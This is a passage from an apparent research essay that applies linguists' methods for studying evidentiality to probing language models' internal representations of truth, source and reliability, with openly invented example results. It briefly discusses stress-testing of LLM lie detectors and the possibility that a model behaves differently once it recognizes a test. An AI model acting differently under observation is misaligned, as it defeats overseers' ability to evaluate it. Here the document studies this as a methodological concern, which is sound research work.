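The results would support a reading based on truth only if the claims about ice and candles stayed together, and apart from the one about lightning, even when the false answer is the more likely one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) makes false answers more likely than true ones by using a prompt that contains example questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards such answers. Adding a truth direction should change whether the model relies on a claim, but not its answer about how often people say it.

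If the model sorted by commonness, "ice floats" would group with the claim about lightning. But commonly repeated claims are often widely believed, so the same grouping could reflect belief. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, vary belief while holding truth fixed by comparing false claims that a historical figure such as Darwin would have accepted with false claims on the same topics that he would have rejected. When Llama 3.3 70B played such figures, truth-probe scores fell less for the claims they would have accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. A researcher could add belief to the grid in the same way.

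The two main signs that a grid lacks the relevant distinction are a leading factor that breaks up under a controlled contrast, as source did, and unnamed clusters that recur on new claims but cut across all 12 cells. The researcher would then read the statements in each cluster, guess what they share, and build a new kit that varies it. Friedman and Duede mention a real case where labels made a difference. For a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, classifying the board in terms of black and white gave very different results from classifying it in terms of "my turn" and "your turn".

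### Looking outside the kit

Majid advises linguists to find out where else speakers use a form and what it typically refers to there. The researcher follows this advice by collecting news stories, e-mails and forum posts, and having people mark which accounts are first-hand and which are reliable. In the invented results, the reliability direction separates reliable from unreliable accounts with an AUROC of 0.78. The source direction separates first-hand from second-hand accounts with an AUROC of only 0.56, which is little better than guessing.

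The model may therefore make little use of source unless someone asks about it. Or ordinary writing may express source so differently that the kit's direction no longer fits. To show that the model uses reliability in such texts, the researcher has to repeat the intervention on them. For example, if a user forwards a rumour about a product recall and asks what to do, adding the reliability direction should make the model's advice more definite.

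### Where models are easier to study than speakers

One speaker would need two and a half hours to describe 600 items at the pace Majid estimates, and would probably tire long before the end, whereas a model does not tire. Earlier questions can influence a speaker's later answers, but with a model the researcher can start a new conversation for each question. The researcher can also change the model's activations directly, which has no equivalent in linguistic fieldwork.

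However, the answers from the 75 people in the Turkish experiment show what speakers of the language have in common, while 75 runs of one model show only how much that model varies. To learn what models have in common, the researcher would need to repeat the study on several of them, including some that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

### Where the comparison breaks down

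A linguist and a speaker can look at the same object. *What can different types of linguistic data teach us on evidentiality?*, by Kittilä, Jalava and Sandman, describes a study of spoken Tibetan by Zuzana Vokurková that depended on this. Speakers who judged covered objects by sight mainly used verb forms that express how certain they were, but they used evidential endings when they could touch the objects. With a text-only model, the researcher can only describe what Ana saw or touched, so the kit tests how the model handles other people's evidence.

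Karakaş and Şimşek mention that a model's information can come from its input, retrieved documents, what it retains from training, or inference. A model might distinguish these sources without distinguishing what people see from what they hear. A researcher could test this by putting a fact in the prompt, having the model recall it, or having the model calculate it, and then comparing the activations across the three cases. These sources may be better categories for a model than "seen, heard or inferred".

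Models also respond to changes in the prompt less predictably than people do. Karakaş and Şimşek gave ten language models, many of them small and adapted to Turkish, sentences like those in their human experiment. Gemma-3-27B shifted in the same direction as people, using the direct ending in 98.5% of its usable answers for trustworthy sources and 88.9% for less trustworthy ones. Orbita-v0.1 shifted in the opposite direction, with 67.5% for trustworthy sources and 81.5% for less trustworthy ones. Most of the others showed no clear effect, and some gave few or no usable answers. These results may not apply to the best current models.

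Noël measured a similar problem in probes for a model's awareness of being tested. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. When Noël also varied technical choices that published descriptions don't specify, such as which layers and tokens to include, those choices accounted for 27.5%. A study of source should therefore use several wordings and report its technical choices.

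The model's training text also includes a great deal about eyewitnesses, rumours and deductions. Kittilä and colleagues point out that older grammars do not discuss evidentials as such, because their writers did not know the notion. A researcher studying a model has nearly the opposite problem, because the model can probably sort statements into "seen", "heard" and "inferred" on request. Success on clear examples is therefore weak evidence that the grid fits.

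Borderline cases are more informative. One Tariana speaker saw in his bank account that a payment had arrived and told Aikhenvald in a voice message. He used the inferred form because he had seen the account and she had not. Another researcher might have listed this in a grid as "seen". A kit for models could include security footage, bank statements and overheard phone calls, where the model's boundaries might differ from those in the researcher's grid.

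### Do test results hold in ordinary use?

Linguists have long argued about how well tests reflect everyday speech. Kittilä and colleagues describe a questionnaire in which 134 Finnish speakers chose between a particle for hearsay and one for what the speaker can sense or infer. In one item, a champion chilli eater could not taste the chilli that a friend claimed to have put in the food. All but two people chose the hearsay particle. But the format pushed them to choose one of the particles, and in conversation they might have used neither.

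Aikhenvald avoids elicitation and works from stories, conversations and voice messages. But Vokurková found some Tibetan verb endings so rarely in conversation that she had to elicit them. A study of models likewise needs both ordinary text and constructed sentences. A rumour and an official announcement about the same ferry will seldom both turn up in ordinary text, but 600 constructed sentences about what Ana saw, heard or worked out are unlike anything a user would normally write.

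Some evidence suggests that probe results depend on the setting. *Believe It or Not* (2025) applied truth probes to chats that contained a false fact. The scores were high even in the original model, which had not been trained on the false fact, so the probes may not work well on chats. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a study of two models working together, in which one model's assertion could change how the other represented the truth of a statement. The same claim may therefore score differently on a probe after someone in the conversation has asserted it.

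A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. The researcher can put the ferry stories into realistic e-mails and check whether the reliability direction has the same effect. If the effect disappears, the model may have recognized the original test, or the e-mail format may have changed how it processed the story. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher would have to vary the format and the apparent purpose of the prompt separately, as Devbunova did. If the effect remains, it is more likely that the model uses the reliability distinction outside tests, at least in e-mails.
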